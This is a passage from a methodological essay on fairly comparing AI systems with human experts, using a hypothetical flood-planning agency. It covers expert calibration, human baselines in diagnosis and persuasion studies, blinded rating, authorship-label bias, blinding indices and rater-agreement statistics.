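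The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.68 to 0.94, in some workshops after introductions of about a minute, and people with more years of experience got higher ratings. But the ratings had no statistically significant relation to accuracy in any workshop, before or after the discussion. With groups of 13 to 25 people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant. In four of the six workshops, people with higher ratings were somewhat more accurate after the discussion. Reputation may therefore be a weak sign of accuracy, but it is still a poor way to find the best planner.

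The group's average estimate after discussion was about as accurate as the best-regarded person's own estimate, or more accurate, in all but one workshop, where that person did slightly better. So an AI that outperforms the agency's most respected planner may still do worse than an ordinary group of planners who have discussed the problem.

Other credentials have a mixed record. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions connected with the Great Barrier Reef. Their titles, employers, ages and previous advisory work on the reef made no clear difference, but those who had published at least one paper or report were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that years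 of work had no significant effect on how accurately people judged wounds, but a relevant formal qualification did. I know of no credential that predicts good judgement in every field, and the agency has no evidence that any does so for flood planners, so it should test the planners.

### Testing planners on questions with known answers

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for doing this, which Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in detail in *Expert Elicitation*. The organisers mix the questions they care about with calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value.

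If an expert judges her own uncertainty well, about one true answer in ten will fall outside her ranges. With ten questions, three or more would fall outside by chance only 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2%. The accuracy score is a probability of this kind, so an overconfident expert scores close to zero. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by giving a very wide range. The organisers multiply the two scores and use the result to weight each expert's answers to the real questions. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

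Most experts score poorly when their accuracy is tested. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies with about 320 experts, and only 87 had an accuracy score above 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. In one study, of invasive species in the Great Lakes, the scores of nine well-qualified experts ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and the weighted answer used only two of them. Cooke and colleagues later extended the collection to 530 experts in 49 studies, and about three-quarters failed at the same threshold.

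To check whether the differences were just luck, they also shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance would allow. When they set the weights using some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, the weighted answers beat a plain average in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke is assessing his own method, but the data are public.

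The flood agency could take its calibration questions from its unpublished logs. It might ask how many hours passed between the first warning and water reaching the bridge road in a past flood, or how many of 300 households left within six hours of an evacuation order. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator similarly built the calibration questions from past changes in food prices. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because, as Colson and Cooke report, experts do no better on them than other people, and the scores don't predict performance on the real questions.

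Such a test measures only estimation, and a planner who knows exactly how fast the river rises may still forget to find drivers for the buses. The agency should therefore also have each candidate write a plan for an old flood that isn't among the 40 problems. If it then drops the weaker candidates, it must report that it compared the AI with its better planners. It could instead keep everyone and check whether the AI's lead shrinks against the planners who did well.

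### Time, briefing, tools and practice

The planners and the AI should each work as they would in a real flood, with the same facts and the same deadline. Their other conditions don't need to be identical, and couldn't be. Limiting a human planner to the five minutes that the AI takes, for example, would be unreasonable. The agency should also record how long the planners spend. If most of them stop after 50 minutes of their four hours, the human baseline is the quality of a 50-minute plan.

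Giving the planners and the AI the same briefing is difficult because planners normally work from maps, phone calls and gauge readings, which somebody has to turn into a file for the AI. If that person writes "water will cover the only road from hour 28", they have already done some of the planning. This probably helps the AI more, since an experienced planner would have seen it on the map. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their executive questions, which assume that the information given is factual and complete, although managers sometimes have to plan with poor data. The agency could leave some of the poor data in the briefing, such as a gauge stuck at 2.1 metres while neighbouring gauges rise.

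Preparation also counts as planning time. If an analyst spends three hours preparing a file that only the AI needs, and the AI then produces a plan in five minutes, the total is three hours and five minutes.

Planners should keep the tools they use at work, such as river models and past plans. AI assistants are a harder case, because many planners may already use one. Banning assistants would test these planners in conditions they no longer work under, while allowing them would compare the AI system with people who also use AI. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, argue for evaluations in which people and AI work together. A buyer that intends to keep its planners would learn most by testing planners alone, the AI alone, and planners using the AI.

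The planners and the AI system should also get equal practice. If the vendor gets ten sample problems with scores to adjust the system, the planners should get the same ten. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should describe the resources that human participants had and any differences between the human test and the AI's. The flood agency could adopt the same rule.

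### Physicians without their usual resources

A Microsoft study of medical diagnosis shows how much the conditions human experts work under matter when interpreting a large AI lead. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an exercise in which a physician or AI starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the answers.

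Twenty-one physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly. Microsoft's system, running on OpenAI's o3 model, reached about 80% and spent less on tests ($2,396 a case, against the physicians' $2,963). A more expensive version reached 85.5%. These AI scores cover all 304 cases, while the physicians attempted only the 56 newest. That difference doesn't explain the gap in accuracy, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56.

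The physicians in the study by Nori and colleagues worked under restrictions they wouldn't face in a clinic, where physicians normally look things up and ask colleagues. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries. All 21 physicians were generalists, who might refer cases like these to a specialist. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent 11.8 minutes per case.

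The physicians also had less chance to improve through practice. Microsoft's developers could refine their system on the 248 older cases, but the physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right.

The best physician scored 41%, so comparing the AI with that physician instead of the average one halves the ratio but leaves a wide gap. A team might have done better. If five physicians each had an independent 19.9% chance of solving a case, at least one would solve it 67% of the time. That is still below the AI's 80%, and it assumes that the team always recognises the right answer. A team that included the right specialist could do much better, but the study has no data on such a team.

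Microsoft's system simulates a team by having one model play five doctors who debate the case. The simulated team accounts for little of the system's lead in accuracy. o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and no such team, although it spent far more on tests.

The study is therefore strong evidence that the AI solved these puzzles far more often than generalists working alone from memory. It doesn't show that the AI outperforms a hospital, and Nori and colleagues ask whether individuals or hospital-like teams are the right comparison. Newer models would presumably score higher, but that wouldn't resolve the doubts about the human baseline. The flood agency can avoid the search problem by inventing its own planning problems, so that the planners can keep their usual tools without finding the answers online.

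### Several grades of expert against one AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, went to unusual lengths to give the human side a fair chance. They studied persuasion, but their design would also suit planning. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers measured how much further agreement moved than it did after a neutral chat. They repeated this with human persuaders of several skill levels.

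| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Paid research | Live practice | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | £24 | None | 3 hours | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | None | None | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours | 1.5 hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours | 7 hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

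The AI beat every grade of human, but its lead over random laypeople was about twice its lead over coached debaters. A study that tested only the random laypeople in the first row would have found the right winner but badly overstated the AI's lead over skilled people. The table also gives a reason not to use pay or career experience as a measure of skill. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned nearly six times as much per hour as the tournament laypeople, but did no better than them. The canvassers' experience may not have suited typed conversations with strangers. The tournament had picked its laypeople from 1,154 entrants by testing them on the task itself.

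Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for individuals who could beat the AI. The highest of their 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. They had adjusted extreme results towards the group average to allow for luck. Without that correction, three persuaders scored significantly higher than the AI, but with 318 tests at the 5% level, chance could produce about 16 such results.

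The coaching was generous. Forty-three debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. They went on to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which was not statistically significant. (The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the researchers analysed each study separately, which is why the 6.0 differs from the table's 4.6.)

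The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length. Debaters had typed about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The AI did 4.2 points worse with the limits than without them, so they account for the tie much more than the coaching does.

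Whether the limits are fair depends on the claim being tested. A campaign that uses AI to send messages has no reason to slow it down, so the unrestricted comparison shows who would win in practice, and the restricted one helps to explain why. The flood agency could also run both comparisons. If the AI's 20-page plans beat the planners' four-page plans, a second comparison with a four-page limit for everyone would show whether the AI plans better or just writes more.

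Some conditions still put the humans at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the conversations but may have slowed the humans down. The AI also followed a strategy that earlier research had found most effective. Other conditions favored the humans. The debaters chose the issues, and in a separate experiment the canvassers raised money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had represented for seven years, though the AI still raised more.

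### A baseline that may flatter the humans

The design of the European test of executive questions favoured the human experts. The headline scores, 92.4% for the experts and 56.9% for the best model, come from different sets of questions, because the experts answered only 33 of the 413. An appendix gives the models' results for the same 33.

| Measure | Humans, 33 questions | Best model, same 33 | Best model, all 413 |
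|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 92.4% | 39.4% | 56.9% |
| Checklist items met | 94.9% | 54.8% | 61.9% |
| Average rubric score (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.04 | 4.14 |
| Ranked first | 74.2% | 9.1% | 49.5% |

Correcting the mismatch widens the human lead from 35.5 points to 53. All six models solved a smaller share of the 33 questions than of the full set, so the 33 were probably harder than average for AI. Those questions may not have been hard for the humans, who had set the questions and checklists themselves.

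In the paper's own example, the task is to write a one-page memo advising a German grocery chain on which of three expansion plans to choose. The checklist requires the memo to break down capital spending for each of five years, compare labour costs with and without entry into Italy, and compare five financial measures with a scenario of not entering at all, but the question asks for none of this. One model wrote a sensible memo with a clear recommendation, and the two raters gave it 2 and 1.5 out of 8. Another experienced executive might have scored no better, but the checklist's author would have known what to include.

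The way the researchers selected questions further biased the test against AI. Before accepting a question, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer it and another AI model grade the answer against the checklist. If the answers met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per question. The researchers did not require that humans also do poorly on a question.

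A filter like this can make the AI look worse than human planners who are equally good. Suppose the flood agency drafts 100 problems. The AI and the planners would each write a good plan for 70 of them, and the two sets of 70 are unrelated. The agency then discards half of the problems that the AI handles well. Of the 65 that remain, the AI handles 35 well, or 54%, while the planners still handle about 70% well. The effect in the European study was probably weaker, because the filter used a smaller model than the best ones tested, but models often fail on similar problems.

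These flaws affect the checklist most, and it accounts for most of the human lead. On the rubric, which did not vary by question, the humans led the best model by only 0.29 points on the same 33 questions. The preference rankings still suggest that the lead is real, although the same raters had filled in the checklists, which may have influenced their preferences.

The experts' seniority is also unclear. Arnal and colleagues chose them through CV screening and interviews and say they had first-hand professional experience, but don't give their years of experience or job levels. They based the experts' pay on early-career salaries. They also don't report how long the experts spent on their answers or what tools the experts used, while the models answered a single prompt without tools.

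The comparison would have been fairer if the experts had simply answered questions written by someone else. In the finance group, for example, which had ten experts, one could have written the question and checklist, a second could have answered without seeing the checklist, and two more could have rated the answers. The difference between the first two experts' scores would show how much of the 92.4% came from expertise and how much from having written the question and checklist.

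## Rating the plans without knowing who wrote them

The flood agency now has 160 plans, half from its senior planners and half from the AI, and twelve experts to score them. If the experts know which plans the AI wrote, their opinions of AI will affect the scores. Even if they don't know, they may tire, copy one another, or judge every plan against the one they read first. The agency can prevent much of this by organising the rating carefully, and it can measure how well it hid who wrote each plan.

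### The procedure, step by step

The raters should come from outside both the agency and the vendor. A colleague may recognise a planner's habits, and someone who expects the AI to replace her has a reason to mark it down. Planners who work for neighbouring agencies or have recently retired are better choices. Researchers often use raters who are less independent. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, tested an AI system that answers diabetes patients' questions about their glucose readings. Six senior clinicians wrote the human answers, then rated the AI's answers and one another's, but not their own. They may have recognised a colleague's answers.

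An administrator who neither rates nor analyses should replace names with numbers and keep the key until all the scores are in. The raters shouldn't know a planner's seniority or the other raters' scores either. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people evaluate AI models, the researchers hid three things from their raters: which model had helped to produce the work, which experimental group the participant was in, and what score an AI judge had given. (The raters were members of the researchers' own lab, though.)

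The agency has described the scale points in words, but raters can still interpret the descriptions differently, so it should add sample plans from old floods that aren't among the 40 problems. For each dimension, raters would see one plan that deserves a 1, one that deserves a 3 and one that deserves a 5. The samples should include human and AI plans at every level, because if all the 5s came from humans, raters would learn to reward plans that look human.

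Each rater then scores perhaps eight practice plans and discusses the results with the others. They may discover that one rater thinks "use of resources" means thrift and another thinks it means speed. Guo and colleagues clarified two of their six criteria during the rating, telling the clinicians, for example, not to penalise a good explanation for lacking next steps when the question didn't call for any. Scores from before and after the clarification may therefore follow different rules. A practice round would probably have shown earlier that the criteria needed clarifying.

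Each rater should read the four plans for each problem in random order. Suppose raters give the first plan they read 0.2 points too much, because they have nothing to compare it with. If the two AI plans always came first, the AI's average would rise by 0.1, half of the agency's margin. Random order spreads this advantage across the AI and human plans. The agency can make the split exactly equal by having each rater start with an AI plan on five of her ten problems.

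Each problem takes a rater 95 minutes, with 15 for the briefing and 20 for each of the four plans, so ten problems take nearly 16 hours. A rater who tried to finish in two days would probably get tired, skim the later plans and miss mistakes in them, so two problems a day is a sensible limit. The order of the problems should also differ between raters, so that the same problem doesn't always come last.

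A rater's standards can also drift, becoming stricter or more forgiving after thirty plans. This has little effect on the comparison between the AI and the humans, because each rater scores plans from both on every problem, but it does distort comparisons between problems. The agency can check for drift by slipping a practice plan back in near the end and seeing whether its score has changed.

A halo effect occurs when a rater's strong impression of one part of a plan affects their scores for the other parts. For example, a rater who gives a plan a 5 for communication because of its beautiful evacuation map may also give it a 5 for its pumps. To limit this, raters can read all four plans, then score them all on timing, then on resources, and so on. This involves a lot of turning back and forth, but it makes raters look at each plan's pumps before scoring them.

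Raters should score the plans independently. If a retired chief engineer announces that plan 3 is hopeless, two junior raters may agree out of respect, and the agency will count one person's opinion as three separate ratings.

Raters should also give a written reason for every low score and every critical failure. Guo and colleagues made such comments optional and lost useful evidence. Their clinicians flagged a safety concern in 43 ratings of AI answers and 45 ratings of human answers, but explained only 23 of the 88 flags. Twenty of those explanations were about AI answers, and 13 of the 20 concerned the NHS rules on which patients qualify for a type of diabetes drug. The AI and human answers may have contained different kinds of mistake equally often, and the 65 missing explanations could have shown whether they did.

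The raters should talk only after this. Discussion helps catch oversights, such as a rater missing the line in the briefing about water covering the road at hour 28. The agency should use the original scores for its main analysis and record any changes separately, because the most persuasive rater could otherwise decide the result.

### How OpenAI graded professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, followed much of this procedure at great expense. It compared AI models with experts from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers. These experts needed at least four years in their occupation and a strong record, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Additional experts from the same occupations graded the work.

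A grader saw the request, any reference files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The grader then ranked the work and wrote a detailed justification. Comparisons took over an hour on average, and the first time a grader judged a particular task, it took 109 minutes.

For each of the 220 tasks in the public part of the benchmark, every model produced three answers and three graders judged each answer. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model, which take about 2,000 hours of expert time. OpenAI also offers an automated grader, but still recommends human experts. However, all nine comparisons for a task used the same piece of human work, so if its author did worse than usual, all nine were affected. The flood agency has some protection against this because it has a second human plan for each problem.

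Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the written justifications and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

In GDPval in 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. Current models are several generations newer. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, according to EconoTimes (2026).

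Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that graders may have been able to tell which model wrote which output. They removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Until OpenAI changed the prompt, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs also contained stray black squares, which graders could soon have learned to recognise.

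They don't report asking the graders to guess the author, so we can't tell how often the blinding failed. How much that matters depends on how much raters' scores change when they know, or think they know, who wrote the work.

### How much a label changes a rating

Researchers can measure how much knowing the author affects ratings by showing people the same text under different labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used a book by Raymond Queneau that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write versions of 30 of these and asked 556 people whether Queneau's passage or GPT-4's better matched a given style. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels, they chose it 47.8% of the time, roughly a tie. When the labels were swapped, so that GPT-4's passage was labelled as human, they chose it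 61.5% of the time.

Part of that effect may come from Queneau's reputation, since the human label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but only with AI models as judges. If the flood agency labels a plan "senior planner" instead of just "human", the planner's seniority may likewise affect the ratings.

A label can also make raters less careful. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Comments with faulty arguments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when labelled as AI, and 3.35 when labelled as human. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. People who saw comments labelled as human, or as human with AI help, also finished about three minutes sooner than the others. If flood experts behave the same way, they might overlook critical failures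 in plans that they know a colleague wrote.

Several other experiments also found that people judge advice differently depending on who they believe wrote it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), advice scored 3.91 with a human label and 3.60 with an AI label. The AI's texts still scored higher than human ones overall, 4.05 against 3.46, so the difference between labels was about half the difference between AI and human texts. Participants in *Me vs. the machine?* thought the same ChatGPT advice was worse when they knew its source. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found health advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse.

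But the effect is not universal. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labels had no reliable effect on how 254 people rated very short stories, although people assumed that the ones labelled as human had taken far longer to write. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, a study of judgements about Olympic sport, people were slightly more confident when their information was labelled as coming from an AI rather than an expert. Perhaps people trust AI more on questions that look like calculation. Flood planning involves both calculation and judgement, so I wouldn't assume that a label would lower the AI's ratings there. None of these experiments tested expert planners.

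Studies that only ask raters who they think wrote a text produce much larger gaps, which are harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated replies to readers' letters in a Swedish newspaper, some written by the newspaper's experts and some by GPT-4. The clinicians guessed the author correctly only 45% of the time. Yet replies they believed an expert had written averaged 4.12 out of 5 for emotional empathy, against 2.42 for replies they attributed to AI.

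This difference may overstate the raters' prejudice, because they formed their own beliefs about who wrote each reply. A clinician who finds a reply cold may conclude for that reason that a machine wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, raises the same possibility. Experiments that assign the authorship labels therefore give a better estimate of the bias.

### What gives the author away

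Length is often the most obvious clue to who wrote a plan. Guo and colleagues suggested that their clinicians write 150 to 250 words but didn't require it, and they set no limit for the AI. The clinicians averaged 73 words and the AI averaged 211. In 864 ratings, the clinicians identified the author correctly 697 times, were wrong 100 times and were unsure 67 times.

The AI's answers scored 0.78 points higher than the clinicians' on a five-point scale, and there was no evidence that length explained the lead after a statistical adjustment. However, every clinician's answers were shorter on average than the AI's, with averages ranging from 40 to 191 words. With so little overlap in length, the adjustment can't separate the effect of length from that of authorship very well.

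The human text can also be the longest. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues, 2025) compared a human analysis of patient interviews with analyses by three AI models. Longer texts scored higher: 4.56 for the humans' 2,031 words, 4.21 for Gemini's 681, 3.68 for Claude's 412 and 2.65 for GPT-4o's 220. Four texts are too few to show whether the experts rewarded the length or the extra content. Two of the four experts had also worked on the human analysis and knew which one it was.

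In the flood test, raters may be able to guess who wrote a plan. The AI may use the same headings every time, while a planner may abbreviate heavily and mention who keeps the key to the pumping station. The detail about the key is useful local knowledge, so deleting it to hide the author would make the plan worse.

The agency's design gives raters another clue, because each rater sees four plans per problem and the AI's two will probably resemble each other more than the two human plans do. She could pick out the pair without knowing anything about how AI writes. To prevent this, the agency could show each rater one AI plan and one human plan for each of 20 problems, instead of four plans for each of ten. She would still score 40 plans, but reading the ten extra briefings would take another two and a half hours. The number of human–AI comparisons would also fall from 480 to 240.

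### Templates, length limits and rewriting

A template hides differences in layout, but it can also improve the plans. A box marked "fallback options" reminds planners to include options they would have forgotten, which helps whichever side forgets more. The agency can largely avoid this problem by using the form its duty officers already use in real floods, since the AI would have to fill that in anyway.

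Length limits work best when both sides know them before they write, because an editor who cuts a plan afterwards chooses what to lose. A limit can remove strengths as well as padding, as it may have done to the AI in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Neutral rewriting, in which an editor puts every plan into the same plain prose, hides the most about who wrote each plan but also changes the plans the most. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested the effect of style alone by writing financial advice with the same facts, figures and recommendation in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum. When the advice was unlabelled, participants preferred the planner's style to the AI's on eight of ten measures, by 0.27 to 0.60 standard deviations. If the flood agency's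 rubric scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, that would be 0.11 to 0.24 points. An editor's choice of style could therefore shift scores by as much as the whole 0.2-point margin.

OpenAI saw a similar effect on GDPval. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and layout thoroughly, and to avoid odd characters and wordiness, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from better presentation, and rewriting the outputs would erase that part.

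An editor may also accidentally repair a plan. If a planner writes "evacuate in good time" and the editor changes it to "evacuate by hour 12", the edit removes a critical failure. Using an AI as the editor doesn't solve this, and it would turn the human plans into AI-edited ones.

Franke Föyen and colleagues took a lighter approach. They told GPT-4 to imitate a psychologist writing for a newspaper column, gave it 20 published columns to draw on, and made minor edits such as removing bullet points. This was apparently enough to fool the clinicians. But a buyer needs to know how the AI performs as it will be used, so this approach suits the flood agency only if the agency would give the AI the same instructions in practice.

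The agency's best option is probably to use its standard form with a four-page limit. The administrator removes names, filenames and any mention of being an AI, and standardises fonts and dashes, but doesn't change the wording. For ten of the problems, the agency could also have an editor rewrite all the plans and a second set of raters score them. Suppose the AI leads by 0.20 on the originals but by 0.05 on the rewritten versions. The lead shrank either because raters had liked the AI's presentation, because they had recognised and favoured its plans, or because the editor improved the human ones. The agency couldn't tell which from the scores alone, but it would know not to rely on the lead.

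### Testing whether the blinding worked

After all the scores are in, the agency should ask the raters to guess who wrote each plan. Guo and colleagues collected a guess with each rating, which may have encouraged the clinicians to look for clues. Moskalewicz and colleagues didn't tell their two outside experts that AI was involved until they had finished scoring, and then asked them to rank the four analyses by how likely each was to be AI-written. The flood agency could tell raters at the start only that the plans come from several sources, and explain the rest afterwards.

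Clinical trials have the same need to check whether patients have worked out which treatment they got. A common measure is Bang's index, which analysts calculate separately for each group:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all guesses, including "don't know"

It is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every guess is wrong. Three raters guess the author of each of the 160 plans, so the agency has 240 guesses about each side. Suppose the guesses come out like this.

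| Plans by | Correct | Incorrect | Don't know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 132 | 60 | 48 | (132 − 60) ÷ 240 = 0.30 |
| Humans | 108 | 84 | 48 | (108 − 84) ÷ 240 = 0.10 |

The agency would get an index of 0.30 if raters knew the author of 30% of the AI plans and their other guesses were right as often as wrong. Conventions differ on whether that counts as a failure. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, classes anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, which describes a chiropractic trial, accepts anything up to 0.30. The agency should choose its cutoff in advance.

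Bang's index can mislead when raters lean towards one answer. If they call 70% of all plans AI-written regardless of who wrote them, the index is 0.40 for the AI plans and −0.40 for the human plans, even though the raters can't tell the two apart. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) gives an actual case from acupuncture. Of the patients who got real acupuncture, 33 thought it was real and 11 didn't. Of those who got a sham, 36 thought it was real and 9 didn't. The indices are 0.50 and −0.60, although the two groups held almost the same beliefs.

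They propose a simpler measure. Applied here, it is the share of AI plans that raters attribute to AI minus the share of human plans that they attribute to AI. If the agency splits the "don't knows" equally, its raters attributed 65% of the AI plans and 45% of the human plans to AI, a difference of 0.20. With this equal split, the difference always equals the average of the two Bang indices, so the agency can report all three figures with no extra work.

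Petroff and colleagues would also drop the "don't know" option, because its use depends heavily on how staff ask the question. In a heart trial, 29% of patients chose it at one site and 72% at another. The agency could instead keep the option and ask raters who choose it for their best guess.

Small groups give very uncertain results. In *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy*, six of 11 treated patients guessed right, three guessed wrong and two didn't know. That gives an index of 0.27, with a confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.78. With 240 guesses, the interval around the agency's 0.30 would run from about 0.19 to 0.41 if the guesses were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the same 12 people made them all. Raters can also differ greatly. When Guo and colleagues' clinicians named an author, five were right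 at least 82% of the time and the sixth was right exactly half the time. The agency should therefore look at each rater's guesses as well as the total.

Blinding is harder to test with plans than with most medical treatments. Petroff and colleagues advise asking patients to guess their treatment before they can feel it working, but a rater sees a plan's quality as soon as she reads it. If the AI's plans are better and raters expect them to be, they will guess correctly even if the plans are perfectly disguised. The agency should therefore ask raters what they based each guess on. "It used the same headings as the last one" suggests that the formatting revealed the author, while "no human would have checked all six bridges" may only reflect the rater's opinion of the plan's quality.

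For the same reason, the agency shouldn't try to correct the result by keeping only the ratings where the rater guessed wrong about who wrote the plan. If raters assume that good plans are human, those ratings will cover the AI's best plans and the humans' worst.

It is safer to estimate how much the leak could have affected the ratings. The share of plans that raters believed were AI-written was 20 percentage points higher for the AI plans than for the human plans. If that belief lowers a plan's rating by 0.3 points, the leak lowers the AI's average relative to the humans' by 0.06 points (0.20 × 0.3), which the agency can accept. If it lowers the rating by 0.8 points, about the gap that Nahar and colleagues found for faulty arguments, the AI's average falls by 0.16 points relative to the humans', which is most of the margin.

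The same calculation can be applied to the diabetes study, where the blinding plainly failed, with an overall index of 0.69 ((697 − 100) ÷ 864). If recognition alone produced the AI's lead of 0.78 points, the clinicians must have favoured work they took to be the AI's by about 1.1 points (0.78 ÷ 0.69). The label experiments mostly found smaller effects, and these went against AI work. The clinicians' ability to spot the AI therefore probably doesn't explain its lead, and may have reduced it.

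## Measuring how far the raters agree

The flood agency now has three rubric scores for each of its 160 plans. An average of 4 looks fairly reliable if the raters gave 4, 4 and 4. If they gave 5, 5 and 2, the average is still 4, but three other raters could easily have averaged 3. The agency should therefore measure how far the raters agree before it relies on the averages. The statistic it needs depends on the kind of judgement the raters made.

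| What the raters produce | Example in the flood test | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, from two raters | Viable or not viable | Cohen's kappa |
| Ratings of any type, with gaps | Critical-failure flags, when each rater sees only some plans | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Scores | Rubric averages from 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation (ICC) |
| Rankings | Four plans in order of preference | Kendall's tau |

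All four equal 1 when the raters agree perfectly and are around 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of plans on which two raters give the same verdict, but it can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 plans is viable.

| | B: viable | B: not viable | Total |
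|---|---|---|---|
| A: viable | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A: not viable | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 plans. But each of them calls 94% of the plans viable, so if they had handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed 88.7% of the time (0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06). Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

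κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here that is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

The raters agree much less about bad plans than about good ones. Rater A rejected six plans, and rater B rejected only two of those. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a protocol for rating the policies of scientific journals, includes a plan to report agreement separately for "yes" and "no" verdicts. For the 100 flood plans, this specific agreement is 96% for "viable" and 33% for "not viable". The 33% is a concern if the agency is relying on its raters to catch bad plans.

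Kappa can be low because the raters are careless, or because bad plans are rare and a few disagreements therefore lower it sharply. If half of the plans had been viable and the raters had still agreed on 92 of them, kappa would have been 0.84. The agency should publish all four numbers in the two-by-two table so that readers can tell which explanation applies.

Kappa in this form needs two raters who have judged the same plans. In the flood test, each rater sees only ten of the 40 problems, so many pairs of raters have few plans in common. Krippendorff's alpha gets round this by pooling every pair of ratings that exists for the same plan. It compares the average disagreement within those pairs (D_o) with the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set (D_e):

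α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

Alpha treats two category ratings as either matching or not. For scores, analysts usually square the difference, so a 5 against a 1 counts as 16 times as much disagreement as a 4 against a 3. Alpha for the 100 plans above is 0.29, the same as kappa. The agency could use alpha for its failure flags, rubric scores and preferences, as long as it reports a separate value for each.

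Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Four plans make six pairs. If two raters order five of those pairs the same way and one differently, their tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. In the European study by Arnal and colleagues, the tau between raters was 0.34 to 0.43, which corresponds to ordering roughly 67% to 72% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

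### What a 94.4% agreement rate covers

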